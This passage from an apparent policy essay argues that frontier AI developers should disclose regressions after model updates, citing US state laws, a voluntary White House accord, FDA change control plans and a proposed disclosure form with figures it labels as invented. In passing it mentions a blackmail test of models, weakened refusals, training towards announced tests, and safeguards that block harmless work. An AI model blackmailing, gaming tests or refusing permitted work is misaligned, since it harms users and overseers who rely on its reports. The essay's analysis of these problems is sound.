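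California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that have used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, counting later fine-tuning and RL. They must publish a transparency report, which can be a system card, before or when they deploy a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model".

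The law doesn't define "substantially modified". Instead, large developers (those with annual revenue above $500 million) must publish a framework that explains how they decide what counts. Two companies could therefore make similar updates and decide differently about whether to report them.

Every report must list the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must add summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. A developer that dropped support for a language would have to remove it from the list. But the law would not require developers to disclose a loss like the drop in multilingual robustness that Thede and colleagues found after training on legal data.

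New York's RAISE Act, signed by Governor Kathy Hochul in December 2025, closely follows California's law as the New York act now stands amended. It also depends on substantial modification and focuses on catastrophic risk. New York gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in most cases in California. Neither state treats a decline in writing, translation or coding as an incident.

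The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes its text at length. In it, companies agree to monitor their models' "capabilities and alignment" during training and deployment. The examples are cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. An internal team, an outside auditor and an independent board committee are supposed to check that these controls work. Under the quoted commitments, the results go to the board, with no mention of publishing them.

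President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). In December the six companies accepted deadlines to form their internal teams and hire auditors by December 31, and to have minimum standards for their controls by January 31, 2027 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). No deadline applies to the auditors' findings. An auditor could confirm that a company's monitoring works without anyone outside the company learning that the latest update had weakened the model's refusals.

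The Center for American Progress writes that in early August the administration reportedly finished a separate, voluntary federal framework for reviewing frontier models but declined to publish it. Customers therefore can't tell whether a fine-tuned update to a reviewed model needs another review.

### Approving changes in advance

Medical regulators have a more developed system for software that keeps changing. Since December 2022, US law has let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approve a predetermined change control plan along with a medical device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without applying for approval each time.

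The FDA's guidance for devices that use AI divides a plan into three parts. The manufacturer first describes the changes it intends to make. It then explains how it will collect data and retrain, test and release the software, and states the scores a new version must reach. Finally, it assesses the benefits and risks of each change, compares the changed device with the original and considers how the changes might interact.

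A manufacturer of software that detects tumours in scans might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners. Under the plan, it would release an update only if the software still detects at least 90% of the tumours in a fixed test set and correctly clears at least 85% of the healthy scans. An update that detects 93% but clears only 80% fails, and the old version stays in use. The manufacturer can't decide afterwards that the extra detections justify the false alarms.

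A general language model is harder to regulate this way because it has no single intended use and might lose any of thousands of skills, whereas the tumour detector has two main kinds of error. But the approach could suit a narrower product such as Cursor's coding assistant. The company can update it every five hours, and writing a full report each time would be impractical. Cursor could instead publish the permitted kinds of update, the tests and the largest acceptable losses once, then report only when it departs from them.

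Such a plan would need a fixed reference version. If each update may score up to 0.5 points below the one before it, twenty updates can lower the score by 10 points even though each one passes. Testing every update against both the previous version and the one that customers originally accepted would catch this.

### A possible disclosure

The form below is a proposal that no law or code requires. It combines existing practices: Harmon and colleagues' separate counts of losses and gains, Anthropic's use of final snapshots, the change log in the EU code, and the FDA's requirement to set tests in advance. The model and all the figures are invented.

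| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Versions | 3.1 (final checkpoint) against 3.0, which it replaces, with the same system prompt, temperature and reasoning effort |
| What changed | Three weeks of further RL on software tasks, starting from 3.0 |
| Tests | Five, which the developer chose and dated before training; half of the questions are unpublished |
| Known trade-off | Better at repairing software, worse in languages other than English |
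| Form of the failures | In 50 of the 190 newly wrong multilingual answers, the content is right but the answer is in English |
| Harmful answers | 1.2% before (95% range 0.7 to 2.1) and 2.1% after (1.4 to 3.2); increase not confirmed |
| Rollback | 3.0 stays available for twelve months at the same price, and becomes the default again if a larger test confirms the increase in harmful answers |

The results would go in a second table. A safe answer to a harmful prompt counts as correct, and so does a helpful answer to a harmless prompt that looks dangerous. The repeat column shows how many correct answers version 3.0 loses when the developer runs it again. The last column gives the result of the paired test, where a positive number means a net loss.

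| Test | Questions | 3.0 | 3.1 | Lost | Gained | Lost in repeat | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software repair | 1,000 | 62.0% | 69.0% | 40 | 110 | 22 | −5.7 |
| Questions in 20 languages | 2,000 | 81.0% | 77.0% | 190 | 110 | 60 | 4.6 |
| Long documents | 500 | 74.0% | 73.6% | 30 | 28 | 27 | 0.3 |
| Harmful prompts | 1,000 | 98.8% | 97.9% | 17 | 8 | 7 | 1.8 |
| Harmless look-alikes | 500 | 94.0% | 96.0% | 6 | 16 | 5 | −2.1 |

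With five tests, a threshold of 2 would give a false alarm too often, while a threshold of about 2.6 keeps the chance of any false alarm near 5%. By that standard, software repair improved and multilingual ability declined. The change in long documents looks like noise, since the old version loses almost as many answers when it is run a second time.

The rate of harmful answers in the safety test nearly doubled, but the test is too small to establish that the increase is real. If the same rates appeared on 4,000 prompts, z would double to 3.6. Developers would be most tempted to describe this result as "no significant change", but the form describes the increase as unconfirmed and commits the developer in advance to restoring the old version if a larger test confirms it.

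With this information, a company that uses the model to repair software in English would probably upgrade, while one that answers customers in Finnish would stay with 3.0 and run its own tests. Because 50 of the lost answers were correct but in the wrong language, the second company might first try a stricter instruction about which language to use.

### Objections and replies

Developers who announce their tests beforehand may train towards them. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, building on the economist Charles Goodhart, wrote in 1997 that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. Anthropic saw a version of this when training on dilemmas like those in its blackmail test improved the result on that test but not on the separate audits.

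The developer can set the subjects and pass marks in advance but write some of the questions after training, then give those questions to both versions of the model. OpenAI has clarified which of its tests it built after training, so readers can tell them from the ones it built before. An outside auditor could keep the questions, which would also stop the developer from dropping those with bad results.

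Choosing the pass marks afterwards also has a drawback, because readers can see that a model has improved but not how close it is to the limit. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic reported higher scores for Mythos 5.2 on its biology tests without saying what scores would have triggered stronger precautions. In one exercise, graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5.

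Others doubt that detailed outside checks are practical. Trump told reporters that it is "very hard" to have somebody examine these models because they are so complex, as Duball reports. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) argues that the comparable transparency reports and third-party audits in OpenAI's proposed federal framework depend on prerequisites that the proposal does not state.

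Comparing a model with its predecessor is much easier than comparing models from different companies, because one company runs the same questions on both versions and doesn't need to agree with others on tests, settings and scoring. The extra computation is mainly a second run of the old version. Staff still have to read and explain the failures, which would cost a small developer proportionately more. California already reserves its most demanding duties for companies with large revenues, and a rule on regressions could do the same.

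A more serious worry is that a report of weakened safety could help attackers. California's law allows for this risk by letting developers withhold details to protect public safety, trade secrets or security, provided they describe what kind of information they removed and why. Anthropic published a redacted version of its *Risk Report* (2026), which includes a section on the scope of its redactions.

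The proposed form requires only the number of newly harmful answers and a broad category, not the prompts that produced them. If the developer finds a specific method that defeats the safeguards, it can withhold those details until it has a fix, as software companies do with security flaws. Attackers can test a public model themselves, so withholding news of a general decline mostly leaves the developer's customers uninformed.

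The same dispute has arisen over the federal review framework, which the administration kept confidential. On September 9, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocates wrote to Trump asking for its release and arguing that the government should develop it in the open. Security is a weaker reason for keeping a review's rules secret than for withholding its findings, because publishing the rules reveals much less.

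The remaining objection is commercial secrecy, because developers compete partly through their training data and methods, and a precise account of what caused a regression might reveal them. But Anthropic reported Mythos 5.1's losses in honesty and safety without revealing its training recipe. A customer deciding whether to upgrade needs to know that multilingual answers got worse, and perhaps that the developer trained heavily on software, but the exact data mix is more useful to a competitor.

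Developers have a stronger reason for secrecy when they limit a model deliberately, because people who know about a limit can look for ways around it. Even so, Anthropic could have told users affected by Fable 5's hidden limits that a safeguard had applied, without explaining how the safeguard recognised their requests. Anthropic openly warns that Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards will block some harmless work, which at least gives security researchers a reason for a refusal.
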